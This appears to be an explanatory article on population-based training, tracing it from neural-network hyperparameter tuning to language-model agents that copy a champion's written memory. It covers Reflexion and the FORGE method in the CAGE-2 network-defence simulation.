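# Population-based training for language-model agents: selecting, copying and freezing the best solutions

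## What is being trained: language-model agents and their changeable parts

Population-based training is a machine-learning method that runs several learners side by side on the same problem. From time to time, a program scores the learners, copies the better ones over the worse ones, and alters the copies slightly to continue the search. The learners make up the population, and each is a member. A member's measured score is its fitness. The champion is the member with the highest fitness when the members are compared, though it may not truly be the best. Selection means deciding which members to copy and which to overwrite, and mutation means altering a copy.

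Population-based training began in 2017 as a way to tune the training of neural networks. Researchers now apply it to agents built on large language models, where they may copy a page of written advice, a prompt, a program or several billion numbers. Copying works very differently for each of these, so it helps to know first what an agent consists of.

### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program calls it repeatedly and carries out what it writes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

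*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The program surrounding the model, which engineers call the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of tool calls. The prompt grows with each of them, up to the size of the model's context window, which is the most text it can handle in one call.

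Many research agents follow the version of this loop in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had the model write out thoughts between its actions, so that a run became a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations. An action does something outside the model, such as opening a drawer in a game or searching Wikipedia, and brings back an observation. A thought only adds to the text that the model reads at the next step. The model itself stayed fixed and picked up the pattern from one to six worked examples in its prompt.

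How much the thoughts help depends on the task. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia pages, Yao and colleagues got 27.4% of answers right with thoughts and 25.7% without. Reasoning without actions did slightly better, at 29.4%. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, ReAct's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of agents trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. But a plain ReAct agent keeps nothing from one attempt to the next, so after a failure it starts again from the same prompt and weights.

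### The parts that can change

A language-model agent has five parts that someone might want to improve: the model's weights, the training settings, the prompt, the memory and the harness.

The weights are the numbers inside the network. A common way to improve them for agent work is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program checks each one (for example, by comparing a number or running tests), and the training algorithm shifts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Earlier methods graded answers with a learned reward model instead of a checking program.

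This kind of training has settings called hyperparameters. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) lists among them the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the rollout budget (how many attempts the model makes), the clipping that limits how much one update can change the model's behaviour, and the training objective. Bad settings can make training stall or collapse, and the best settings may change as training goes on.

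An agent's prompt and memory are text. Memory here means notes that the agent, or a second model working alongside it, writes from experience and that the harness later puts back into the prompt. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) treats this written context as an essential part of what an agent can improve. The notes are usually rules or worked examples. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) prints some from an agent that solves two-dimensional physics puzzles. One rule, for a puzzle with a catapult, recommends starting with a drop height of −0.5 and then halving the search interval, because changing the height by 0.25 moves the landing point by 1.5 to 2 units. Rules that the agent had collected on easier puzzles raised its success rate on the catapult puzzle to 44%, from 11% for a plain ReAct agent, without any change to the model's weights.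 Prompts, rule lists, worked examples and skill files are text artifacts, meaning written parts of an agent that people or programs can edit without changing the model.

The harness is easy to overlook, but it can have a large effect on an agent's performance. In *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026) studied agents that defend a simulated network of 13 machines for 30 steps. In one comparison, they replaced the simulator's raw output with a short summary from an ordinary program that tracked each machine's state. The mean score improved by up to 76% with the same models. A method that searches only over prompts would miss this gain because it can't change the harness.

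### What an agent can copy in seconds

A text artifact is a few kilobytes and takes almost no time to copy. Any agent can read the copy, including one built on a commercial model with private weights. Training settings are just as small, but they are useful only for training weights.

How quickly weights can be copied depends on their size, the network and the software. *AuroraRL* (2026) puts a model of 8 billion parameters, small by present standards, at about 16 gigabytes, and the size grows in proportion to the parameter count. Copying that model over a one-gigabit line takes about two minutes. Data centres are far faster. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) reports sending about 260 gigabytes of new weights from the machines that train a model to the machines that run it in 15 to 18 seconds. Less than a second of this is spent sending the data, and most of the rest goes into gathering, converting and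 loading it. With specialised networking code, *fabric-lib* (2025) cut the same kind of transfer to 1.3 seconds for models of up to a trillion parameters, where existing software could take tens or hundreds of seconds. These transfers took place within one training run, but copying weights between rival learners is physically much the same task.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reduces how much must be trained and stored. It leaves each large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains only a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saved file for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A machine that already holds the original model can swap one set of corrections, called an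 adapter, for another almost instantly. Xu and colleagues use adapters of rank 8 for their population.

Text and weights therefore differ less in transfer time than one might expect. They differ more in access and in the compute needed to make something worth copying. Copying weights requires having the weights and a recipient with the same architecture. Producing a new rule takes a few attempts and one more call to the model, whereas Xu and colleagues trained each learner for at least 66 hours on four Nvidia B200 processors. A person can also read a rule before passing it on, but can't read an adapter.

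### Reflexion: one agent that learns from its failures

Most population methods that work on text start from a design for a single agent. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third component, also a language model, reads the attempt and its score, then writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The harness stores this lesson, and the actor reads it before the next try. To save space, the memory holds only the last one to three lessons.

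In one transcript from the study, the agent's task in ALFWorld was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first try, it went to desk 1, which held both objects, and took the mug. It then went to desk 2 and tried twice to switch on a lamp that was not there. Afterwards it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second try, it completed the task in three actions.

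The diagnosis in that lesson is doubtful. The order of the search was not the problem, since the agent picked up the mug first again on the successful try. Knowing where the lamp was seems to have helped. A lesson can therefore raise a score for a reason other than the one it states, which does no harm to an agent returning to the same room but could mislead an agent in a different one.

Reflexion's gains were large for their time. With up to twelve tries, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while a ReAct agent that could also start over stopped improving between its sixth and seventh try. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion raised the score from 80% to 91%.

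Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion with and without some of its parts on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. The full version solved 68% and the bare model 60%. When the agent wrote lessons but had no tests to check its programs, it solved 52%, so reflection without a reliable score was worse than no reflection. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored slightly below the bare model (77.1% against 80.1%). There, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's self-written tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval. The method also didn't help with a weak model or in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the researchers stopped after four tries because the agent kept writing unhelpful lessons and found no new approach.

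Agents still learn false lessons, even though today's models are far stronger than those of 2023. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that 5.8% of updates were harmful on BrowserGym, a set of web-browsing tasks, and 12.4% on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory. The paper still uses ReAct and Reflexion as baselines.

### Four agents, four lessons

Suppose an online shop uses four such agents to handle refunds. All four have the same model, the same prompt and an empty memory. Each works on the same request, from a customer named J. Smith who wants money back for an order that has already shipped and that she paid for with a coupon. All four fail, and each writes a lesson. The shop then gives each agent the same ten new requests.

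| Agent | What went wrong | Lesson it wrote | Solved, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched by name and refunded another J. Smith | Find the order by its number, never by name | 5 |
| B | The refund tool refused, because the parcel had shipped | If the parcel has shipped, create a return label first | 7 |
| C | The tool refused, and the agent repeated the request until it ran out of steps | If the tool refuses, it is busy, so keep trying | 3 |
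| D | Created the label, then refunded the full list price | Refund the amount paid, not the list price | 5 |

The lessons differ because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Four runs of one agent diverge within a few steps, and each then meets different obstacles. Agent B's lesson applies to most of the new requests, and Agent C's is false. Agent D got furthest with J. Smith, but its lesson seldom matters because coupons are rare.

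The first of three views about how to run a population is that every agent should copy the winner. Here, that means giving B's memory to all the others. Copying takes no effort, and it rids C of a false belief that C would probably not have corrected by itself. On this view, each failure has already used resources, so the whole population should benefit from the best lesson learned so far. *FORGE* (Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues, 2026) bases its method on this kind of broadcast, in which the champion's memory is copied to all the other members at once.

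But A and D had each learned something true that B does not know, and the broadcast erases it. A second approach is therefore to keep several lines going. A line, or lineage, is a member's chain of ancestors through successive copies. After one broadcast, every memory in the shop descends from B's, so if B's approach turns out to have a limit, no member is left trying anything else. Xu and colleagues similarly write that replacing weights too often reduces the population's diversity. Pooling all four lessons would keep what A and D learned, but it would also give C's false lesson to everyone. A memory also cannot grow forever, because models recall the contents of a prompt less accurately as it gets longer, as Anthropic points out.

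The third view is that the shop should measure better before it copies anything. B's lead of seven out of ten over five could easily be chance. If all four memories were equally good and every agent had an even chance on every request, a given agent would score seven or more about 17% of the time, and the best of the four would do so about 53% of the time. Xu and colleagues face this problem too, and describe their validation scores as noisy because the test runs behind them are often small.

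A designer can take something from each of the three views, but they all draw on the same budget of requests. If the shop uses a request to test B again, it can't use that request to let D try something new.

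## How population-based training began in neural-network tuning

The original problem was how to choose a neural network's hyperparameters. Yu and Zhu (2020), in *Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, use the learning rate to show why this is difficult. A low rate makes training slow, while a high one may keep the network from converging. A constant rate tends to give mediocre accuracy because it is often too high for the last steps, so researchers often lower the rate on a schedule. The designers of EfficientNet, an image-recognition network, multiplied theirs by 0.97 every 2.4 epochs (passes through the training data). Yu and Zhu consider such numbers too tricky to find purely by hand.

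Before 2017, people searched for settings either in parallel or in sequence. In a parallel search, a researcher starts many runs with different random settings and keeps the best one at the end. With enough machines, this takes no longer than a single run. But *Population based training of neural networks* (Jaderberg, 2017), which announced the new method for the AI laboratory DeepMind, pointed out that only a small fraction of the runs will have good settings and the rest waste computing power. In a sequential search, a researcher finishes a run, adjusts the settings based on the result and starts again. A program can make the adjustments instead, but each run still has to wait for the previous one to finish, and the process can take weeks or months.

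Schedules make both kinds of search harder. If a researcher can choose among five learning rates at each of twenty points in training, there are 5²⁰ possible schedules, or about 95 trillion. Most people settled for a constant value or a simple formula.

### One round of the algorithm

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed to start like a parallel search but to act on the results before the runs were over. Each member of the population has its own weights, settings, latest score and step count, and goes through the same loop:

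1. The member trains for a while with its current settings, using gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that improves the training objective.
2. The program scores the member on the measure that the researchers care about.
3. The program checks whether the member is ready for a change, which normally means that it has trained for long enough since the last one.
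4. If it is ready, the selection rule compares it with the rest of the population. The member either keeps its weights and settings or takes over those of a better member.
5. If it has copied another member, the program mutates the copied settings and scores the member again.
6. The member goes back to training.

When time runs out, the program returns the weights with the highest score.

The members don't wait for each other, and no central program has to direct them. They need only a shared place to store their scores and saved weights. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (2019) attributes the method's efficiency to its use of unfinished runs, since most older tuning methods had to train a network almost to the end before they could judge its settings.

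The score in step 2 can differ from the objective in step 1. Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, but many useful measures don't. One example is BLEU, which scores a translation by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Selection only has to rank the members, so it can use BLEU directly.

Jaderberg and colleagues tried three selection rules. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. In a population of 40, the worst eight copy from the best eight and the other 32 carry on, so far fewer members are replaced than in a broadcast. A binary tournament compares a member with one random rival, and the member copies the rival if the rival scored higher. The t-test rule also picks one random rival, but it compares the last ten scores of each, and the member copies only if the rival's lead is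 statistically significant. This makes a single lucky result less likely to trigger a copy.

The program mutated each copied setting by multiplying it by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, or sometimes by drawing a new value from the original range. For image generation, it made larger changes, multiplying by 0.5 or 2. Even small changes compound over many rounds, so ten cuts of 20% bring a learning rate down to about a tenth of its starting value. In the translation experiment, each member trained for 400,000 steps and could change every 2,000 steps, or about 200 times.

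### A problem with two weights

A toy problem from the same paper shows why it helps to copy weights and change settings together. The model has only two weights, θ₀ and θ₁, and its true score is

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²).

The best possible score is 1.2, with both weights at zero. But the training algorithm has no access to this formula. It can only improve a substitute,

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²),

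where h₀ and h₁ are the settings. There are two members, and both start with θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.9. One has the settings (1, 0) and can shrink only θ₀. The other has (0, 1) and can shrink only θ₁. If neither changes its settings, each ends with one weight at zero and the other still at 0.9, for a score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39.

*Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*, a tutorial for the open-source software library Ray, runs a slightly modified version and prints every copy. This version counts θ₀² three quarters as much in the score, so the member that shrinks θ₁ (member X) can reach about 0.59 by itself. Every four steps, the weaker of X and the other member, Y, copies the stronger one's weights and settings, then mutates the settings, including the learning rate.

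After four steps X scored 0.244 and Y 0.064, so Y copied X. The mutation multiplied the copied h₀ by 1.2, but h₀ was zero and stayed zero, so Y still couldn't shrink θ₀. After eight steps X led again, by 0.442 to 0.268, and Y copied it a second time. This time the program drew new values for both settings, 0.92 and 0.63. Y now had X's θ₁, which had fallen from 0.9 to about 0.39, and settings that could shrink both weights. Four steps later Y scored 0.683, more than X could have reached with its original settings, and X copied Y. After 100 steps both members were within 0.0001 of the maximum. Two runs without copying stopped at 0.39 and 0.59.

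If Y had copied X without mutating anything, both members would have been stuck at 0.59. If Y had changed its settings without copying X, it would have had to shrink θ₁ from the beginning. In the original version of the problem, Jaderberg and colleagues found that copying brought most of the gain and mutation added only a little. This is plausible when two members start with complementary settings, because a member that copies the other's weights but keeps its own settings can finish the optimization the other began, though real settings are seldom so complementary.

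### Results on real networks

The 2017 experiments covered reinforcement learning, translation and image generation. Each compared population-based training with a population of the same size whose members trained without copying. UNREAL, Feudal Networks and A3C are designs for reinforcement-learning agents. The percentages are their scores relative to a human's.

| Task | What the members were | Members | Without copying | With copying |
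|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels in 3D | UNREAL agents | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | Feudal Networks agents | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 mini-games | A3C agents | 30 | 36% | 39% |
| English to German | Transformer networks | 32 | 22.30 BLEU | 22.65 BLEU |
| Small images | Generator networks | 45 | 6.45 Inception score | 6.89 Inception score |

The effect of copying varied a good deal between tasks. On DeepMind Lab, copying raised the score on 12 of the 15 levels, made no difference on one and slightly lowered it on two. The gain was large, from 114 to 149, on a level where the agent has to remember the location of a goal in a maze. In StarCraft II, the score for one fighting task rose from 95 to 125, while the score for collecting minerals and gas didn't change.

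Part of the benefit in these games came from sharing lucky discoveries across the population. A reinforcement-learning agent learns only from what it happens to try, so one that finds a good approach early can get far ahead. Copying its weights gives that approach to members that might never have found it.

The translation gain was small, and the network was small and not state of the art. Still, the original settings, which relied heavily on hand tuning, reached only 21.23 BLEU after the same number of steps. The image experiment trained generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. They are hard to tune because the two networks compete and each has its own learning rate. The Inception score rates images by how a trained classifier responds to them. Jaderberg and colleagues selected members with one classifier and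 reported the score from another, so that the population could not simply adapt to the test. They reported a score of 6.89, although the best score that any member ever reached on the final test was 7.02.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers then varied the population size on four Atari games. With ten members, copying lowered the score in two of the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the best agent scored 5,509 with copying and 5,635 without. With 20 members, copying helped in all four games. With 80, the Ms. Pac-Man score was 9,001 with copying and 6,506 without. Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that 20 to 40 members were enough for consistent gains. They blamed the poor results of small populations on greedy selection, which can leave every member stuck on the same mediocre solution.

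The choice of selection rule mattered less than copying itself. In image generation, truncation selection scored 6.89 and the binary tournament 6.74, compared with 6.45 without copying.

For agents, the most instructive test separated the effect of copying weights from that of copying settings. On four DeepMind Lab levels, with a population of 20, the researchers compared the full method with one version that copied and mutated only the settings and another that copied only the weights.

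| Level | No copying | Settings only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-match | 42.6 | 14.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| Watermaze | 27.9 | 33.2 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Horseshoe | 77.4 | 44.2 | 56.3 | 87.5 |
| Random-goal maze | 82.2 | 81.5 | 74.2 | 96.1 |

The full method beat the independent runs on all four levels. Copying only the weights helped on two and hurt on two. Copying only the settings did worse than no copying on three, as expected if a successful member's score depends partly on its weights. Its settings suit a network that has already learned a lot, and may not suit the weaker network that receives them. Four levels are too few to show how large these effects are in general, but the results are evidence against assuming that settings that work for one network will work for any other.

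In both the Atari and the image experiments, all final members of the population descended from a single initial member. Each copy has one parent, so the number of original lineages can fall but never rise. Several lineages lasted a long time before one took over.

### Why the result is a schedule

A parallel search produces a reusable set of values, while population-based training produces a trained network and the sequence of settings its lineage used. The winning network may have trained with one learning rate for the first tenth of the run, a lower one for the next tenth, and so on, and some of that training may have taken place in members of the population that no longer exist.

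These schedules sometimes resembled those experts had worked out by hand. In translation, the learning rate started low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then fell gradually, much like the standard schedule. Others were stranger, and no researcher is likely to have tried the one for dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent memorisation. The dropout rate rose almost tenfold, dropped back to its starting value and then slowly climbed again.

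To find out whether changing the settings during training mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues took the settings that a population had reached by the end of training and used them from the start. The agents did worse than with the full method. Settings that work well for a nearly trained network may not suit a new one.

*Population Based Augmentation* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2019) tested this in more detail. The researchers used the method to choose how to distort training images, such as by rotating them or changing their colours, so that a network wouldn't just memorise them. A population of 16 small networks produced a schedule of distortions, which the researchers then used to train larger networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, one of these larger networks had an error rate of 2.58% with the full schedule. The error rate was 2.66% when they shuffled the order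 of the stages but kept each stage intact, 2.76% when they used the schedule's last distortions throughout, and 2.89% when they gave each batch of images distortions from a random point in the schedule. They ran each alternative only once, and repeated runs of the full schedule varied by about 0.06 percentage points. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that distortions should vary over time, but weak evidence for this particular order.

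Finding a schedule can take less computation than finding a single good setting, even though there are vastly more schedules to choose from. Ho and colleagues explain that two schedules with the same beginning can share the training for that part, so the program only has to compare what comes after. A fixed setting needs nearly a whole run of its own before anyone can judge it. The group's search took about five hours on one graphics processor. AutoAugment, an earlier method that looked for fixed distortions, reached about the same accuracy but took an estimated 5,000 processor-hours. Reusing a schedule has since become routine enough that Ray includes a tool for it.

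The schedule is not guaranteed to be good. Selection depends only on current scores, and *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that this greediness can leave a network performing worse than one trained with a good hand-tuned schedule.

### Games, cars and robot hands

The method spread fastest in reinforcement learning, where training is unstable and results depend heavily on luck. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. The agents played with and against one another, and the program used their matches to estimate each agent's chance of beating another. If an agent's chance of beating a rival fell below a threshold, it copied the rival's weights and settings, then played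 1,000 games before it could change again.

Population-based training also evolved the agents' rewards. The result of a five-minute match gives little information about which of several thousand actions were good, so each agent had its own table of rewards for events such as picking up a flag. Gradient descent trained the agent to collect those rewards, while selection favoured the agents that won. An agent whose table gave too much reward for something useless lost matches, and selection removed its table. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players. Two professional game testers practised against a pair of them for twelve hours and still won only a quarter of their games on unfamiliar maps.

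Similar populations later learned to play Doom, where *Sample Factory* (2020) used eight agents and selected them by wins alone, and StarCraft II, where DeepMind's AlphaStar trained in a league of agents. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes how Waymo used the method outside games, on a network that detects pedestrians and cyclists. The resulting network produced 24% fewer false alarms than the hand-tuned version while finding over 99% of the pedestrians, and the search took half the computing power of a random search. The engineers had to build a test fast enough to run every 15 minutes and broad enough to predict performance on the road.

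The clearest comparison with independent runs comes from robotics. *DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated robot arm with a four-fingered hand to grasp, throw and turn objects. After every 20 million steps of simulated experience, a member checked its rank in the population. The top 30% continued unchanged. The middle 40% kept their weights but mutated their settings, and the bottom 30% copied a member from the top and mutated the copied settings. Each setting had a one-in-five chance of being multiplied or divided by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.5. Selection began only after 200 million steps, so that copies of one lucky member couldn't fill the population at the start.

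DexPBT has no central controller. Each member reads the others' scores and saved weights from a shared folder and decides whether to copy. If a machine fails, the others use its last saved result. A member that starts late because its job was queued competes against older versions of the others that have the same amount of experience as it has.

Training began with a loose target, in which the object had to come within 7.5 centimetres of the right position, and tightened it to one centimetre as a member improved. Counting successes alone would have favoured members still on the easy version, so Petrenko and colleagues ranked members mainly by how far their target had been tightened, and by their number of successes once it had reached one centimetre.

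The experiments compared eight members that copied from each other with eight independent runs, using the same amount of computation per member and in total. The population did better on every task. On the hardest one-armed task, which was to move an object through a series of positions and orientations, none of the independent runs reached the one-centimetre target. With 32 members and twice as much training for each, the best agent managed more than 42 successes in a row, out of a possible 50. One member of this larger population put the object down on the table, turned it and picked it up again, which was slower but made a drop less likely. The 32-member run took eight times as much computation as the eight-member run, so it shows that the method can use more machines, but not that a larger population is more efficient.

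### From settings to text

Much of this design works just as well for a prompt or a written memory. Selection can use any score that ranks the agents, and a shared folder is enough to connect them. The natural baseline for comparison is still a set of agents that run independently.

In a population of neural networks, each member may train for millions of steps between rounds of selection. Those steps produce most of the improvement and give a member time to recover from a mutation. Petrenko and colleagues left each mutated member alone for 50 million steps because a change that helps later can lower the score at first. A prompt has no gradient steps between copies. Running it again gives a better estimate of its score, but the prompt improves only if someone rewrites it. An agent that writes its own memory is closer to the 2017 design because it adds lessons between copies, although some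 of those lessons will be false.

Text also can't be adjusted in small numerical steps. Learning rates of 0.0008, 0.001 and 0.0012 will probably give similar results, and Ho and colleagues described their image distortions with 60 numbers so that the search could move towards good ones gradually. But a small edit to a sentence can reverse its meaning. In the refund shop, Agent A's rule was to find an order by its number and never by name. Swapping "number" and "name" would make the rule cause the mistake that A wrote it to prevent. Random edits are therefore of little use, and a language model usually has to write the changes. The model can read the record of a failure and aim the change at the cause, which multiplying a number by 0.8 can't do, but it can also get the cause wrong.

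Finally, a population of prompts doesn't produce a schedule in the same sense. A network's learning rate in its first hour of training has a lasting effect on its weights, but an agent with fixed weights reads only its current prompt, so an earlier version matters only if some of its text remains in the current one.

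## The case for copying the champion's memory to every agent

FORGE (Failure-Optimized Reflective Graduation and Evolution) is a training method built around copying the champion's memory. Bogdanov and colleagues, of Carleton University and Defence R&D Canada, presented it in May 2026 at a conference on agentic systems. It combines champion selection, broadcast and freezing without changing the underlying model's weights.

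### The network that the agents defend

FORGE's agents play CAGE-2, a simulated attack on a company network with 13 machines in three groups: five user, four enterprise and four operational. Bogdanov and colleagues also used CAGE-2 in *Context, Reasoning, and Hierarchy*, their companion study of agent design. The attacker enters at the edge of the network and works towards one operational server. It scans for machines, breaks into one, moves on to the next group, gains administrator rights and then does its damage. Firewalls separate the groups, so the attacker has to take over several machines along the way, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

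The defender takes one action per step for 30 steps. It can monitor the network, analyse one machine closely, try to remove malicious software, restore a machine to a clean state, or install a decoy service to distract the attacker. Restoring always works, unlike removal, but it carries a large penalty and deletes the machine's decoys. At every step the defender also loses points for each machine the attacker controls, most of all for operational machines. Nothing earns points, so a perfect episode scores 0. A defender that does nothing averages about −219, one that acts at random −154, and a simple hand-written strategy −59. The top agent on the public leaderboard, trained with deep reinforcement learning, scored −3.47.

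Early mistakes can ruin an agent's score. In the companion study, two versions of an agent faced the same attack. One restored machines 12 times, starting at step 4, and finished at −13.3. The other installed 13 decoys and restored nothing until step 25. By then the attacker had taken the operational server, which lost the agent about 13 points on each of 16 steps, and the agent finished at −211.2. This second version had extra tools for questioning and criticising its own reasoning, and using them led it to wait.

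Scores in CAGE-2 therefore have a heavy tail: a few terrible episodes can dominate the average. An agent that scores −15 in nine episodes out of ten and −210 in the tenth averages −34.5. If a new rule cuts the disasters to one episode in a hundred, the average rises to about −17, although the ordinary episodes are no better. Because one sentence of good advice can halve the average loss, CAGE-2 is a favourable place to try sharing memories.

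### From one failure to every member's memory

Each member of FORGE's population is a small hierarchy of ReAct agents. In the version in Bogdanov and colleagues' companion study, a planner chooses the action, an analyst examines one machine on request, and a third agent ranks up to three possible actions. The planner starts with a short description of its role and a glossary of the five types of action, but no map of the network, no account of how the attacker works and no tactical advice. The researchers kept the software's files for learned rules and examples empty in that study, but FORGE presumably fills them.

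The inner loop resembles Reflexion. When an episode goes badly, a separate reflection agent reads the record and turns it into a piece of memory. The reflection agent uses the same language model as the defender, so no stronger model supplies the knowledge. Bogdanov and colleagues tried storing memory as rules, as worked examples, and as a mixture of both.

In the episode that ended at −211.2, for instance, a connection to port 4444 was one of the signs of intrusion. A reflection agent could use the record to write the rule "If a machine has a connection to port 4444, restore it now instead of adding a decoy". Written as an example instead of a rule, the same lesson would consist of the network's status at that moment, a line or two of reasoning and the command to restore the machine.

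The outer loop divides training into stages. During a stage, the members play and learn separately. Even members that start out identical soon differ, because the details of the machines and the attacker's progress vary at random and each member runs into different problems. Between stages, FORGE copies the best-performing member's memory to the population. The members then add their own lessons to that memory, and these additions serve as mutations. A member graduates when its performance settles at a good enough level, and FORGE then freezes its memory and stops training it.

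The paper's abstract doesn't give the population size, the number of stages, the exact rule for choosing the champion or the threshold for graduation. These choices matter because, for example, a champion with a good average over fifty episodes is a safer source for every agent's memory than one with a good average over five.

A simple calculation shows why repeated broadcasts could work so well. Suppose that a good defence takes three lessons, each building on the one before, and that an agent has a one-in-five chance of learning the next lesson in any stage. If ten agents train for four stages without copying from one another, the chance that at least one of them learns all three lessons is about 24%. If the program instead copies the most advanced agent's memory to the others after every stage, the whole population advances whenever any agent learns the next lesson. This happens in 89%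 of stages, and the chance of learning all three lessons rises to 94%, with the same number of episodes played. The calculation assumes that the program can always tell which agent is ahead, which is hard to achieve in practice.

### What "7.7 times better" means

Bogdanov and colleagues tested FORGE with four language models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B) and all three forms of memory, for 12 combinations. They compared it with zero-shot agents, which have no learned memory, and with Reflexion agents that learned in isolation. FORGE had a better average return than both in all 12 combinations, improving on zero-shot by a factor of 1.7 to 7.7 and on Reflexion by 29% to 72%. The share of episodes that scored below −100, which the researchers count as major failures, fell to about 1% in the best case.

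Since no score is above zero, "times better" has to refer to the size of the loss. An agent that averages −154 and becomes 7.7 times better averages −20. The percentages probably follow the convention of the companion study, where a change from −214.7 to −51.4 counts as an improvement of 76% because 76% of the loss has gone. On that reading, the two sets of results convert to a common scale:

| FORGE compared with | Reported gain | Share of the loss removed | An average of −100 becomes |
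|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, smallest gain | 1.7 times | 41% | −59 |
| Zero-shot, largest gain | 7.7 times | 87% | −13 |
| Reflexion, smallest gain | 29% | 29% | −71 |
| Reflexion, largest gain | 72% | 72% | −28 |

Even the smallest gain over Reflexion is substantial. The improvement factors over zero-shot are harder to judge, because changes to the harness can have effects of the same size in CAGE-2. In the companion study, Bogdanov and colleagues raised Qwen's average from −218.2 to −28.6, a factor of 7.6, by replacing the raw network data with summaries and dividing the work among three agents, none of which learned anything between episodes. FORGE's agents already had a hierarchy, so its gains presumably add to at least some of this improvement.

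Weaker models gained disproportionately from FORGE, and the researchers suggest it may narrow the gap between models. Part of this pattern could come from the scale. Without any memory, the companion study's hierarchical agents averaged −24.0 with Grok and −183.1 with Gemini 2.5. If both matched the leaderboard's best score of −3.47, Grok would have improved by a factor of 7 and Gemini by a factor of 53. A stronger model starts closer to the best score, so its improvement factor can't be as large.

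But a weak model doesn't automatically benefit from good advice. Reflexion failed to help one in 2023, and in the companion study Gemini 2.5 scored below −150 in at least 48% of episodes under each of twelve agent designs. Bogdanov and colleagues suspected that it wasn't capable enough to produce the structured replies their software required. FORGE's success with a model of this kind is therefore informative. The researchers tested mid-tier and inexpensive models, though, so it's unclear how much the method would help the strongest current ones. A model that already knows to restore a compromised machine quickly has less use for a note about it.

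### Rules or examples

Examples produced the best returns for three of the four models. Rules offered the best combination of cost and reliability, using about 40% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for). The three models that did best with examples did worse with the mixed memory, which contained both examples and rules. Extra text in a prompt can make results worse. In the companion study, Llama's return improved by 44% when the researchers removed raw network data from a prompt that already had a summary and a history of actions.

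Broadcasting the champion's memory takes almost no computation, but every agent then has to read it many times, so its length matters. The companion study's software starts a fresh planner at every step. If FORGE does the same, a 1,000-token memory adds at least 30,000 tokens to a 30-step episode, and more if the planner calls the model several times per step. This would be a considerable increase, since the hierarchical agents in the companion study used between 56,000 and 142,000 tokens per episode without any memory.

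Examples are also tied more closely than rules to the situation that produced them. An example shows the exact form of a command and when to use it, which probably helps a weak model, but it also includes the names of particular machines and the details of one attack. A rule leaves most of this out, so a person can check it more quickly and it is more likely to apply elsewhere. FORGE's tests can't show whether rules work better on other networks, because the agents trained and played on the same one.

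Some evidence weighs against letting a model write its own advice in either form. *SkillForge* (2026), which evolves a library of written skills while training an agent, cites a finding by Li and colleagues that self-generated skills have negligible or even negative benefits compared with skills from outside. It therefore uses a model from a different family to write the changes. FORGE, however, did well with a single model both acting and writing the advice.

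Selection may explain the difference. If a reflection agent writes a harmful rule, the member that uses it scores lower and is unlikely to become the champion, so the rule is unlikely to be copied to the other agents. This is a strong argument for copying the champion's memory, because the reflection agent doesn't have to be right every time if the scores can separate its good advice from the bad.

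### Is the broadcast responsible?

FORGE differs from isolated Reflexion agents in several ways, any of which could explain its better results. To examine one of them, Bogdanov and colleagues ran a version without graduation, in which every member kept learning. The performance gains remained. The researchers concluded that the gains come from broadcasting the champion's memory and that graduation mainly saves computation.

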